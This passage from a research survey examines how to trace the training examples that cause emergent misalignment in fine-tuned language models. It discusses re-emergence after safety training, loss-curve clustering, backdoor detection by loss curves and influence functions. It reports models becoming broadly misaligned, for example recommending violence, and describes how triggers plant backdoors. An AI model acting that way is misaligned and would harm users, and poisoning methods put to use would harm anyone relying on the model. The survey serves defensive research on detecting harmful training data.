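Zhao and colleagues also alternated between training on unsafe data and training on safe data. Each round of safe training removed the model's bias, but the bias returned as soon as the model was trained on the biased examples again. A model that reproduces an example badly may therefore still retain what it learned from it.

Huang and colleagues offer a theory of how this could happen. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. Let a_i be the probability of answer i among the model's aligned answers, b_i its probability among the misaligned ones, and p_i its share of the training data. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single token and training on one token does not carry over to others, one training step changes S by approximately

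ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) [ (a − b)·p − S Σ a_i² + (1 − S) Σ b_i² ]

The term (a − b)·p is the "driving force", which is positive when the training data looks more like the model's aligned answers than its misaligned ones. The other two terms make up the "rebound force", which pushes against the current state. In a mostly misaligned model, S is small, so the last term dominates and pushes S back up. This term is largest when the misaligned answers are concentrated on a few possibilities.

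Safe training can return S to its original value without restoring b. Suppose there are two misaligned answers and the harmful dataset contains only the first. If the model's misaligned probability is split evenly between them, b·p is 0.5. If earlier harmful training has left 90% of it on the first answer, b·p is 0.9, and the same data pushes the model towards misalignment almost twice as strongly. The two models would behave equally well until someone resumed the harmful training. Huang and colleagues call the resulting speed-up rehearsal priming.

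The test on emergent misalignment trained models in three stages, first on up to 8,192 examples of bad advice, then on correct advice, and then on the bad advice again. For a fair comparison, the third stage started from checkpoints whose misalignment rate was within three percentage points of the rate before any bad advice. Models that had trained longer on bad advice in the first stage became misaligned faster in the third. Experiments on safety training and on positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern.

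They also looked for the residue directly by measuring the probability the model gave the bad advice at those matched checkpoints. For the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average log-probability per token was between −2.32 and −2.34 before any training on the bad advice, and between −2.13 and −2.16 for models that had first trained on it for 1,024 steps. This raises the typical probability of a token from about 10% to about 12%, and the increase appeared in all three seeds. But the original model had not been trained on either the bad advice or the correct advice, so part of the increase could come from learning how advice is usually worded. A steady rise with longer exposure would be evidence against that explanation, but on this task the rise was uneven, and in one seed the longest exposure left the smallest residue.

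If the residue is real, a ForgetFilter score based on generated text can fall to its old level while the loss on the training response stays lower than it was originally. Recording each example's loss before the harmful training, after it, and after the safe training would distinguish examples the model has forgotten from those it has only stopped producing. Huang and colleagues averaged over the whole dataset, so it is unknown whether some examples leave more residue than others.

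The results for insecure code are less clear-cut. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the open model GPT-OSS-20B misaligned by training it on insecure code, suppressed the behaviour in various ways, and then resumed training on insecure code. The table gives the misalignment rate (%) after different numbers of insecure examples in that last stage. The first row shows the original model being trained on insecure code for the first time.

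| Model before the last stage | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.45 | 13.31 | 19.11 | 26.52 |
| Misaligned, then trained on secure code | 4.58 | 11.29 | 14.87 | 16.84 |
| Misaligned, then trained on general safety examples | 3.83 | 7.21 | 10.48 | 14.82 |
| Misaligned, then suppressed with PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.67 |

PEARL, the paper's own method, uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for recovering from the opening words of its earlier misaligned answers. Misalignment barely returned after PEARL. Even after ordinary safety training, it rose more slowly than it had the first time, which is the opposite of what rehearsal priming predicts.

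The two results may be compatible, because the experiments differ in several ways. Huang and colleagues used base models with little prior safety training and very small learning rates, and stopped the corrective training once behaviour had returned to baseline. He and colleagues used a finished chat model and a set of safety examples that may have taught it more than it originally knew. Misalignment may also return faster only during the first few hundred examples. He and colleagues used three other models to score the answers after 500 insecure examples. Misalignment was higher in the model that had received safety training than in the original under one judge's scores (13.88% against 5.61%), but lower under the other two. By 2,000 examples, the original model was worse under all three. How fast misalignment returns thus depends heavily on how a developer suppressed it, and Zhao's finding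 that it returns immediately may not carry over to insecure code.

### From toxic text to insecure code

A model fine-tuned on toxic text learns to produce the same kind of text, so it stops being toxic when it forgets the examples. In emergent misalignment, the unwanted behaviour extends well beyond what the training examples show. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made broadly misaligned and fine-tuned it on safe data for 35 steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Matching the safe data to the type of harm therefore made little difference to the broad misalignment, whereas it did matter in the experiments in the ForgetFilter appendix.

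By the end of this corrective training, however, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment while leaving more of the habit of writing insecure code. The forgetting rate on the insecure examples could therefore be small even in a run that removed nearly all the broad misalignment. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to safety lowered the misalignment rate of their safety-trained model from 3.62% to 0.88%.

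The broad misalignment may also persist in contexts that the standard questions don't test. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, which brought misalignment on the standard questions close to zero. With a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The problem may be larger if a filter misses some insecure code, since models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers under the same system prompt.

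ROUGE-1 is poorly suited to code. A function that is open to SQL injection may differ from a safe one by a single line. If the training response has 100 words and the model changes five of them after safe training, s falls from 1.00 to 0.95 and r is 0.05. The filter would keep the example even though the model no longer reproduced the flaw at all. The loss on the few tokens that create the vulnerability would be a better score, but computing it requires knowing which tokens those are.

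The need for matching safe data is harder to avoid. A developer who discovers emergent misalignment usually sees the broad behaviour first, such as a model recommending violence. The natural safe data would be peaceful answers to questions about conflict, which have little in common with insecure Python. Secure code would be a much better match, but a developer who knows to use it already suspects the code and could check it with a security scanner.

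When every example in the dataset is insecure, most might exceed the threshold, since all of them conflict with secure code. There is also no particular reason to expect the most easily forgotten examples to contribute most to broad misalignment. If rehearsal priming is right, the examples that have a lasting effect on the model could be more damaging.

No published work appears to test ForgetFilter or the forgetting rate on insecure code or bad advice. In the direct tests on these datasets, Reddy and colleagues compared gradients, and Paulo and colleagues used influence estimates and a content classifier. Researchers could test forgetting with existing materials by fine-tuning a model on a mixture of insecure and secure code, continuing on secure code held back from the mixture, and checking whether the rise in each example's loss separates the two kinds. The educational dataset would be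 a demanding control because it contains the same insecure code. Even if the AUC were high, researchers would have to retrain without the flagged examples to see whether those examples cause broad misalignment.

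## Grouping examples by their loss curves

If harmful examples reinforce one another during training, as insecure answers probably do, their losses might fall together even when no single example stands out. A clustering algorithm can look for such groups without labels. It compares whole loss curves and groups examples whose curves are similar, whereas a dataset map reduces each example's history to two numbers. A developer who had traced one harmful example could then treat the rest of its cluster as suspect. This works only if examples with similar curves also have similar effects on the model's behaviour.

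### Clustering the curves

Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, used clustering to shrink fine-tuning datasets. They wanted to train on fewer examples without losing accuracy, and were not looking for bad data. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on the dataset and record every example's loss at regular intervals.
2. Group the resulting curves with K-means.
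3. Draw the same number of examples at random from each cluster, or the whole cluster if it is too small.
4. Fine-tune the large model on the examples drawn.

K-means starts with K provisional centre curves and assigns each example to the nearest one. It then replaces each centre with the average of its members and repeats. The distance between the curves of examples i and j is

√[ Σ (L_i(t) − L_j(t))² ]

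summed over the checkpoints t. This distance depends on the height of a curve as well as its shape. Suppose three examples have losses of (3, 2, 1), (3, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 3) at three checkpoints. The first two curves are 1 apart. The first and third are about 3.5 apart, although both fall by 1 at every checkpoint. Clustering the changes in loss would group the first with the third instead.

In the main experiment, the small model was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million weights, and the dataset was MathInstruct, a collection of 262,040 mathematics problems with worked answers. The team recorded each example's loss every 500 steps, which gave about twelve points per curve over three passes through the data, and grouped the curves into 100 clusters. They then trained a model about six times larger on 30,000 selected examples, 11% of the data, and it did better than the same model trained on the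 full dataset. Both runs had the same number of steps, so using less data did not shorten training.

The clusters were also interpretable. One held open-ended algebra questions, and another held multiple-choice questions that needed several steps of reasoning. But such clusters may not isolate harmful data, because clusters of insecure code might likewise form around the type of program or the format of the request, with the more and less damaging examples spread across all of them.

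Equal sampling also favours small clusters, which could be dangerous. Suppose three clusters contain 4, 50 and 200 examples and the budget is 30. The method takes all 4 from the first cluster and 13 from each of the others. If the 4 are harmful, their share of the data rises from 1.6% to 13%. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further than equal sampling. It splits loss curves into two clusters and repeats the examples that the model learns late, which improves the model's mathematics. Someone removing wrong labels from a dataset might delete those same examples. Judging whether a cluster is good or bad therefore requires outside evidence about its contents.

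### Unusual curves and planted backdoors

A small set of trusted examples can supply that evidence. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) used such a set to find backdoors in image classifiers. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner, to some training images, and usually changes their labels too. The trained model then works normally except on images that contain the trigger, for which it gives the answer the attacker chose.

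Earlier defences assumed either that models learn backdoored images unusually fast or that they learn them unusually slowly. Alex and colleagues found both patterns, and one attack whose images had a higher loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. Their defence, BaDLoss, therefore flags any curve that is far from the clean ones. It trains a model for 30% of the usual number of epochs and records every example's loss after each epoch. The defender knows that 250 of the examples are clean. For example i with curve s_i, the score is

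Σ ln(‖s_i − g‖ + 10⁻⁸)

where the sum runs over the 50 clean curves g nearest to s_i. The defender removes the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

Each dataset contained several kinds of planted backdoor at once. The table gives the attack success rate (how often a trigger produced the attacker's answer), averaged over the attacks.

| Dataset | BaDLoss | Average of the other defences |
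|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 7.98% | 63.44% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 10.29% | 74.83% |
| Imagenette (larger photographs) | 19.17% | 41.74% |

On ImageNet-1k, with 1.2 million images, BaDLoss cut the average success rate from 88.57% to 15.61%.

These figures measure the retrained model and are weak evidence of how precisely BaDLoss picks out the poisoned images. About 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so when the defender removes 40%, at least four in five of the removed images are clean. In the CIFAR-10 tests with one attack at a time, BaDLoss lowered average accuracy on ordinary images from 91.9% with no defence to 85.1%. On the traffic signs, single attacks still succeeded 32.7% of the time on average after BaDLoss, compared with 9.7% after an older method that tries to reconstruct the trigger.

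Several weaknesses of BaDLoss that Alex and colleagues describe would matter for insecure code. BaDLoss did worse on Imagenette, which has only about 9,500 training images, and they suspect that loss curves vary more in small datasets. The insecure-code dataset is even smaller, with 6,000 examples. They also warn that BaDLoss may flag rare but harmless examples, and that the share of poisoned data affects how fast a model learns it. At some intermediate share, the poisoned curves could look just like the clean ones.

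All of these experiments used images. *GradSentry* (2026) looks for backdoors in the fine-tuning data of language models, but it analyses each example's gradient rather than its loss curve. It reports that the gradients of poisoned examples are less concentrated in a few dominant patterns than those of clean ones. Backdoor data is also easier to find than the data behind broad misalignment, because the poisoned examples share a trigger that the model can learn.

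### The same curve with opposite effects

BaDLoss needs only a difference between poisoned and clean curves. Extending suspicion from one example to its whole cluster requires more, namely that similar curves imply similar gradients. Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. Let ε be the largest distance between the curves of examples i and j on the small model, and let δ be the largest distance between an example's curves on the small and large models. Then, according to the theorem,

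‖∇L_i − ∇L_j‖ ≤ (2ε′ + 2CD²) / d, where ε′ = ε + 2δ

for the gradients on the large model. C is a limit on how sharply each loss curves as the weights change, D is a limit on how far the weights move, and d is the distance between two checkpoints. The theorem assumes that a quadratic function describes each loss well throughout fine-tuning.

We can test this with a variant of the earlier two-weight case, in which two examples had the same loss curve but opposite effects on misalignment. The first example now has gradient (1, 1), the second has gradient (1, −1), and the loss on misaligned answers has gradient (0, 1). A joint step adds the two training gradients to get (2, 0) and moves the weights by (−2η, 0). The first-order formula gives the following changes in the losses.

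| Step taken on | First example | Second example | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both examples | −2η | −2η | 0 |
| First example only | −2η | 0 | −η |
| Second example only | 0 | −2η | +η |

The two curves coincide in joint training. A developer who deleted the second example because its curve matched the first's would remove the only example limiting the misalignment. SmallToLarge would not distinguish between them and might keep either one.

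This case contradicts the theorem, so the theorem must contain an error. If the gradients stay constant, the losses have no curvature and C is 0. The curves coincide, so ε is 0, and using the large model as its own proxy makes δ 0 as well. The right-hand side is then 0, so the theorem requires the gradients to be equal, but they differ by (0, 2), which has length 2. The contradiction remains if we add a little curvature. If both losses have curvature C = 0.01 in every direction, with D = 2 and d = 1, the curves still coincide and the theorem allows the gradients to differ by at most 0.08.

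The error is in the last step of the proof. Yang and colleagues correctly bound the dot product of the gradient difference and the movement between two checkpoints. They then divide by the length of the movement and treat the result as a bound on the whole gradient difference, but it bounds only the part along the movement. In the example, the difference (0, 2) is perpendicular to the movement (−2η, 0), so their dot product is 0 however large the difference is.

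A loss curve therefore reflects, to first order, only the part of an example's gradient that lies along the path training took. Twelve checkpoints give eleven changes in loss, each measuring the gradient along one movement of the weights, but even in Pythia-70M two gradients could differ in 70 million directions. In real training, each batch also pushes the weights slightly off the main path, so losses recorded after every batch could pick up some of these differences. Checkpoints 500 steps apart mostly average them out.

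A model that becomes misaligned must have moved in a direction that favours misaligned answers, so its loss curves contain some relevant information, but possibly not enough to identify the examples responsible. If the gradient for misaligned answers is instead (0.6, 0.8), a joint step lowers the loss on those answers by 1.2η, so training on the pair causes misalignment. The first example alone would lower that loss by 1.4η and the second alone would raise it by 0.2η, yet the two examples still have identical loss curves. How often real examples differ in this way is an empirical question that depends on how much of the gradient for misaligned answers lies along the training path.

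The accuracy results for SmallToLarge still hold despite this. When the method draws many examples at random from a large cluster, the parts of their gradients off the path tend to have roughly the same average as in the full cluster. This averaging doesn't help with judging single examples, or with inferring how a whole cluster affects behaviour that no one measured during training.

### Splitting a curve by direction

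The total change in loss can also hide differences along the path itself. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split each example's loss into contributions from separate directions in weight space. Their method is called POLCA. For a direction b of length 1 and a movement Δθ between two checkpoints, the contribution to the change in the loss on example x is approximately

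(b·∇L(x)) (b·Δθ)

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up the contributions over training gives one curve per example per direction. The team chose directions in which the overall training loss curves most sharply, recomputed at intervals, and discarded those along which the average loss did not fall.

Suppose the weights move by (−1, −1), and two examples have gradients (1, 1) and (2, 0). Both losses fall by 2. The first example's loss falls by 1 along each axis, while the second's falls by 2 along the first axis and doesn't change along the second. If (0, 1) is again the gradient for misaligned answers, only the first example promotes them, and splitting the loss curves by direction would show this difference.

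The team tested POLCA on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. Clustering ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but did not isolate the digits that required carrying, which made up at most 51.4% of any cluster. With POLCA, the highest share was 97.3%. This comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it clusters the data separately for each of up to 50 directions and so has many more chances to produce one nearly pure cluster. But digits that required carrying also made up 90% of a cluster along one of the two leading directions, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

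They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Along one direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. The ordinary loss curves of both groups were smooth. Of the evidence covered here, this comes closest to showing that a language model's loss curves can hide opposing effects, though the effects concern grammar and the model is tiny by current standards.

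POLCA cannot separate the earlier pair of examples with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), because joint training never moves the weights along the second axis. Along that axis, b·Δθ is 0, so both examples get a contribution of 0. The method only divides up changes that occurred during training, so it adds no information about directions in which the weights never moved. It would also be hard to use on large models, because it requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation to find the directions.

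### Flat losses and perturbed checkpoints

A more basic difficulty is that fine-tuning produces loss curves that are hard to cluster. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss changes little as the weights move from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Each example's loss relative to the others also changes little, so the curves are poorly separated. Coauthors Wenhan Yang and Baharan Mirzasoleiman belong to the research group behind SmallToLarge, and Mirzasoleiman was also that paper's last author.

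Flat loss curves are a particular concern when studying emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that in some runs the training loss drops quickly and then levels off. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that misalignment emerges late, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. The most informative part of a loss curve may therefore come before the misalignment that a developer wants to explain.

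Jin and colleagues address this with TEMP, which measures losses at artificial checkpoints beyond the end of fine-tuning. The direction of fine-tuning is v = θ_f − θ₀, where θ₀ is the original weights and θ_f is the fine-tuned weights. Starting from θ₀, they take a series of steps along v, with random noise scaling each entry of v separately. The average loss is about 1.05 times the original at the first checkpoint and three times the original at the last. As the model gets worse, the losses of examples that were hard to tell apart during fine-tuning spread out, and the team clusters the examples by these losses.

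They selected examples from a set of 23,493 medical questions with long reasoning traces and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the selected examples. The table shows average accuracy (%) on ten medical tests.

| Selection method | 250 examples | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.4 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 55.1 |
| SmallToLarge | 54.4 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| TEMP | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 57.7 |

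SmallToLarge did no better than random selection here, although it came second to TEMP on a Llama model. Flat loss may be the reason, but the two methods also differ in other ways. SmallToLarge took its loss curves from a model with half a billion parameters, while TEMP used the 7-billion-parameter model itself. TEMP also discards easy questions and prefers examples whose loss rises most under perturbation. Removing that preference lowered accuracy at 1,000 examples from 57.7% to 56.5%, and removing the clustering as well lowered it to 55.3%. Clustering at perturbed checkpoints thus seems to add about one percentage point.

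Jin and colleagues also prove a theorem about gradients, and theirs is worded more carefully. It limits only the difference between two gradients along v. Even that limit is weak, because when two examples have identical losses at every perturbed checkpoint, the theorem allows their gradients to differ along v by about 71% of the largest difference its assumptions permit for any pair. The abstract's claim that such examples "provably induce similar gradients" is therefore too strong.

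For the pair with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), v lies along the first axis. Randomly scaling its entries never moves the weights along the second, so the two losses stay equal at every perturbed checkpoint. In a real model, nearly all entries of v are nonzero, so the noise does push the weights off the path. About half the squared length of each step is in these random directions. But TEMP works best with around eight checkpoints, and eight random directions among billions are unlikely to provide much information about misaligned answers.

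A perturbation aimed at misalignment would be more useful. If someone moved the weights by (0, −η), which makes misaligned answers more likely, the first example's loss would fall by η and the second's would rise by η. This works because g_i·g_j is symmetric, so training on an example lowers the loss on misaligned answers by as much as training on misaligned answers lowers the loss on the example. A developer could fine-tune the model very slightly on misaligned answers and look for the training examples whose loss drops most. This would estimate each example's influence, but it requires a collection of misaligned answers, which isn't needed to compute loss curves.

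*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) instead perturbs a trained model in many directions. It samples many sets of weights near the trained ones, favouring those that keep the training loss low, and calculates the covariance between the losses on each pair of inputs. With small random perturbations of equal variance σ² in every direction, this covariance is approximately σ² g_i·g_j. In the two-weight case, the covariance with the misaligned answers would be σ² for the first example and −σ² for the second, so the two examples would no longer look alike.

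The method separated addition from division in a small model trained on both, and it grouped photographs into sensible categories such as dogs, birds and vehicles. Adam and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of one kind of influence function. It needs a lot of compute because every example has to go through every sampled model.

### Trying it on insecure code

No published work appears to have tried any of these methods on emergent misalignment. Even if clustering worked, a small proxy model might be a poor guide. SmallToLarge requires an example to have similar curves on the small and large models, and a model with 70 million weights may never become broadly misaligned. Reddy and colleagues found that gradients computed with one model don't always match another model's harmful answers. Recording the curves on the misaligned model itself would be safer, but it would lose most of the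 compute saved by using a small one.

The clusters should also be large enough for a retraining test to detect the effect of removing one. Dividing 6,000 insecure examples into 100 clusters leaves about 60 in each, or 1% of the data. Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential fifth of the bad advice and saw only a modest difference, so the effect of removing 60 examples would probably be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Five clusters of about 1,200 would give the test a better chance. The random removals used for comparison should match each cluster in response length and starting loss, because the five clusters might differ mainly in how long or unfamiliar the programs are.

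## Ranking bad-advice examples: influence functions against training loss

Influence functions directly estimate how a training example affects misaligned answers, which the example's loss curve doesn't measure. However, they need a sample of misaligned answers to start from. Paulo and colleagues tested influence functions on datasets in which every answer is bad advice, and compared them with a ranking by training loss.

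### Deriving the influence function

The surest way to find an example's effect is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for 6,000 examples takes 6,000 extra training runs. An influence function estimates this effect using a single trained model. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Under the Influence* from the effect of giving one example slightly more weight in training.

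Let θ* be the weights that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Let φ be a number that measures a behaviour, such as how strongly the model favours misaligned answers. If example m gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ_i(θ) + ε ℓ_m(θ)

At the new minimum, θ_ε, the slope is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ_i(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ_m(θ_ε) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the weights move:

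H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ_m = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_m

Multiplying by ∇φ, the slope of the behaviour with respect to the weights, gives the influence of example m on φ:

dφ/dε = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_m

A positive influence means extra weight on m strengthens the behaviour. Removing m is equivalent to setting ε to −1/n, so it should change φ by about −1/n times the influence.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. In directions of high curvature, a small movement makes the model much worse on the rest of the data, so a single example can move the weights only a little. Multiplying by H⁻¹ therefore shrinks the example's effect in those directions.

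Including the inverse Hessian can change the ranking. For example, a model might have two weights, with a curvature of 4 along the first and 1 along the second, and ∇φ = (1, 1). If example A has the gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −1), A scores 2 and B scores 1 without the Hessian. With it, A's score falls to 2/4 = 0.5 and B's stays at 1, so B becomes more influential than A.

### Making the calculation affordable

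A model with 100 million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store or invert. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is rarely true of neural networks. The usual remedy for this is damping, which adds a small constant λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian so that the inverse exists.

EK-FAC, the main approximation in the bad-advice experiments, builds on an older method, K-FAC. K-FAC replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, each example's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and an error signal at its output. K-FAC treats these vectors as statistically independent, so two small matrices can replace the layer's one large matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs,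 this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million.

The independence assumption is wrong to some degree, and EK-FAC partly corrects for it. It keeps the main directions K-FAC finds, projects real gradients onto them, and measures their average squared size along each direction. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that this correction improves influence estimates. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement in their experiments and used plain K-FAC.

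These methods made influence functions usable on large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model in earlier work had 300 million.

### TracIn and the link to loss curves

TracIn needs no Hessian, because it adds up gradient products over the training run. For a training example m and a query q, such as a misaligned answer, the total is

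Σ η_t ∇ℓ_m(θ_t)·∇ℓ_q(θ_t)

over the steps t that used m.

Summing this total over all training examples approximates how much q's loss fell over the whole of training, with each example contributing a share. This holds whether q is a misaligned answer or a training example, so loss curves and influence scores come from the same table of gradient products. A training example's loss curve shows how the rest of the data affected that example, whereas its influence score shows how it affected the misaligned answer.

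Many studies simplify TracIn by using only the last checkpoint, which amounts to an influence function without the Hessian. This takes much less compute, but it leaves out information from earlier in training.

### Influence that changes during training

That history may matter, because Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's influence on another can rise, fall and change sign as a model learns.

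Their clearest case is a small network that learns the features of objects, first separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early in training, the "dog" example helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example hurt its performance on "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" and recording the losses over time showed the same pattern. When the team left out an example only for short periods, the effect was largest in the period when its estimated influence peaked.

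The Pythia language models showed similar changes. Very early in training, opening delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict closing ones and vice versa, but soon each made the other harder to predict.

A theory in the same paper explains the peaks. It treats a transition as a shift from one solution to another, with a share π of the probability still on the old one. The influence between examples i and j is minus the covariance of their losses, and the transition adds to this covariance

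π(1 − π) × (difference in i's loss between the two solutions) × (difference in j's loss)

The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 halfway through the transition and only 0.09 when π is 0.9, so influence can peak in the middle. The effect is strongest for examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions.

This gives some reason to hope that loss curves could help with emergent misalignment. If misalignment appeared in a sharp transition, the examples whose losses changed most at that moment might be the influential ones. But the theory replaces ordinary training with an idealised statistical process, and Lee and colleagues did not study fine-tuning on harmful data.

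TracIn also has trouble when an example's influence changes during training. If an example contributes +3 early in training and −3 later, the total is 0. That may be a fair estimate of its overall effect, but it hides that the example mattered at both stages. A score from the last checkpoint would show only the −3.

### Do influence functions work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then used influence functions to look for the training example that most influenced a harmful answer. When half the data was harmful, the top-ranked example was harmful 82.5 to 95% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, this fell to between 0.1 and 7.3% for Llama 2, no better than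 picking at random, and to between 10 and 21% for Mistral. For an answer about insider trading, the top-ranked examples were harmless ones about recycling paper and linear regression. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts put a harmful example first at least 96% of the time, although on Mistral it found few of the other harmful examples when they were rare.

Of the three reasons given for the failure, the strongest is that fine-tuning may not reach a clear minimum, which is a real problem for the derivation.

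They argue that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost the same in every direction, and therefore useless, and offer a theorem that this happens when the Hessian has low rank. But low rank isn't enough, because along a direction with curvature h, the damped inverse is 1/(h + λ), which is close to 1/λ only if h is much smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1 and h = 10, the damped inverse is about 0.1, while 1/λ is 10. Low rank means most directions are flat, but training gradients tend to lie in the steep ones. Still, leaving the Hessian out made little difference in several of their tests.

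They also point out that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights the same distance, 0.13, although harmful fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests to 91% and harmless fine-tuning left it below 1%. However, this distance doesn't measure the direction of movement, whereas the influence formula includes ∇φ so that only movement that affects the behaviour counts.

EK-FAC, which Li and colleagues did not test, also performs poorly in a stricter test. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and compared the predicted effects of changing the data with the actual effects. The table shows the average rank correlation between the two over 50 test passages.

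| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

MAGIC computes the exact effect of each example's weight by working backwards through the entire training run. SOURCE approximates this effect using a few checkpoints, and TrackStar is a compressed influence function designed for very large datasets. *MAGIC* (2025) warns that ordinary influence approximations are not guaranteed to be correct when the loss has many minima, as it does in deep learning. Quirke and colleagues recommend exact methods when the exact order of the examples matters.

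Two later papers partly defend influence functions. One of them, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), considers the range of models that training could produce from different random seeds. In that setting, influence functions are a limit of the exact calculation, without the assumption that the loss has a single minimum. This suggests testing an influence score against the average of several retraining runs.

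Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores on small language models whose training data they controlled. They trained one model on text that contained a grammatical pattern and another on the same text without it, which confirmed that the first model had learned the pattern from the sentences containing it. They then checked whether the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while a simple keyword search reached 100%. Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

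For two of the four patterns, the method worked well only when it compared influence on a correct sentence with influence on an incorrect one. A score based on a single harmful answer, as in Li and colleagues' tests, may fail for the same reason, since much of what it measures is common to all answers.

Even a good score may not help if no small part of the data is responsible for the behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 general examples and tried to remove habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained the relevant words. Removing the 10% that EK-FAC or any other method they tested ranked highest was mostly no better than removing 10% at random, though refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Many of the habits also appeared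 after training on coding problems alone, and Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out an assistant persona that the model already has. If a harmful persona works the same way, many different examples could bring it out, and plenty would remain after filtering.

### Scoring the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues used three datasets of 6,000 wrong answers each, about cars, careers and education. They set aside 100 examples from each and used LoRA to train a model, mainly OLMo 3 7B, on the other 5,900. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 16, or about 369 steps. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). Answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned. Before this training, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned.

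Some of the questions ask for advice about emergencies or safety, which is close to the training data, and these produced the most misaligned answers. But the rate of misaligned answers also rose on questions about the model's worldview, which have little to do with careers or cars.

∇φ was calculated by comparing the ten answers to each question. Each answer's weight is its score minus the average score, so scores of 1, 2 and 9, which average 4, give weights of −3, −2 and +5. Multiplying each answer's gradient by its weight and adding the results largely cancels whatever the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, and leaves the direction that separates good answers from bad ones. This avoids a weakness of the tests that used a single harmful answer.

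The score for a training example is the cosine similarity between this direction and the example's gradient at the last checkpoint, with or without the EK-FAC correction. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradient, so the score can rank examples but doesn't estimate how many percentage points each one adds. Building the direction from only half of the questions gave almost the same results, so the scores don't seem to depend on building it from the same questions used in the test.

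Paulo and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, as the baseline. It labelled every training example unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probability it gave that label. They caution that these probabilities were not calibrated for the task and that a better measure of harmfulness may exist.

### What retraining showed

Each condition had twelve runs, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three data orderings. The table shows the removal results for career advice alongside those for WildGuard. Each fifth contains 1,180 examples.

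| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | nearly 55% |
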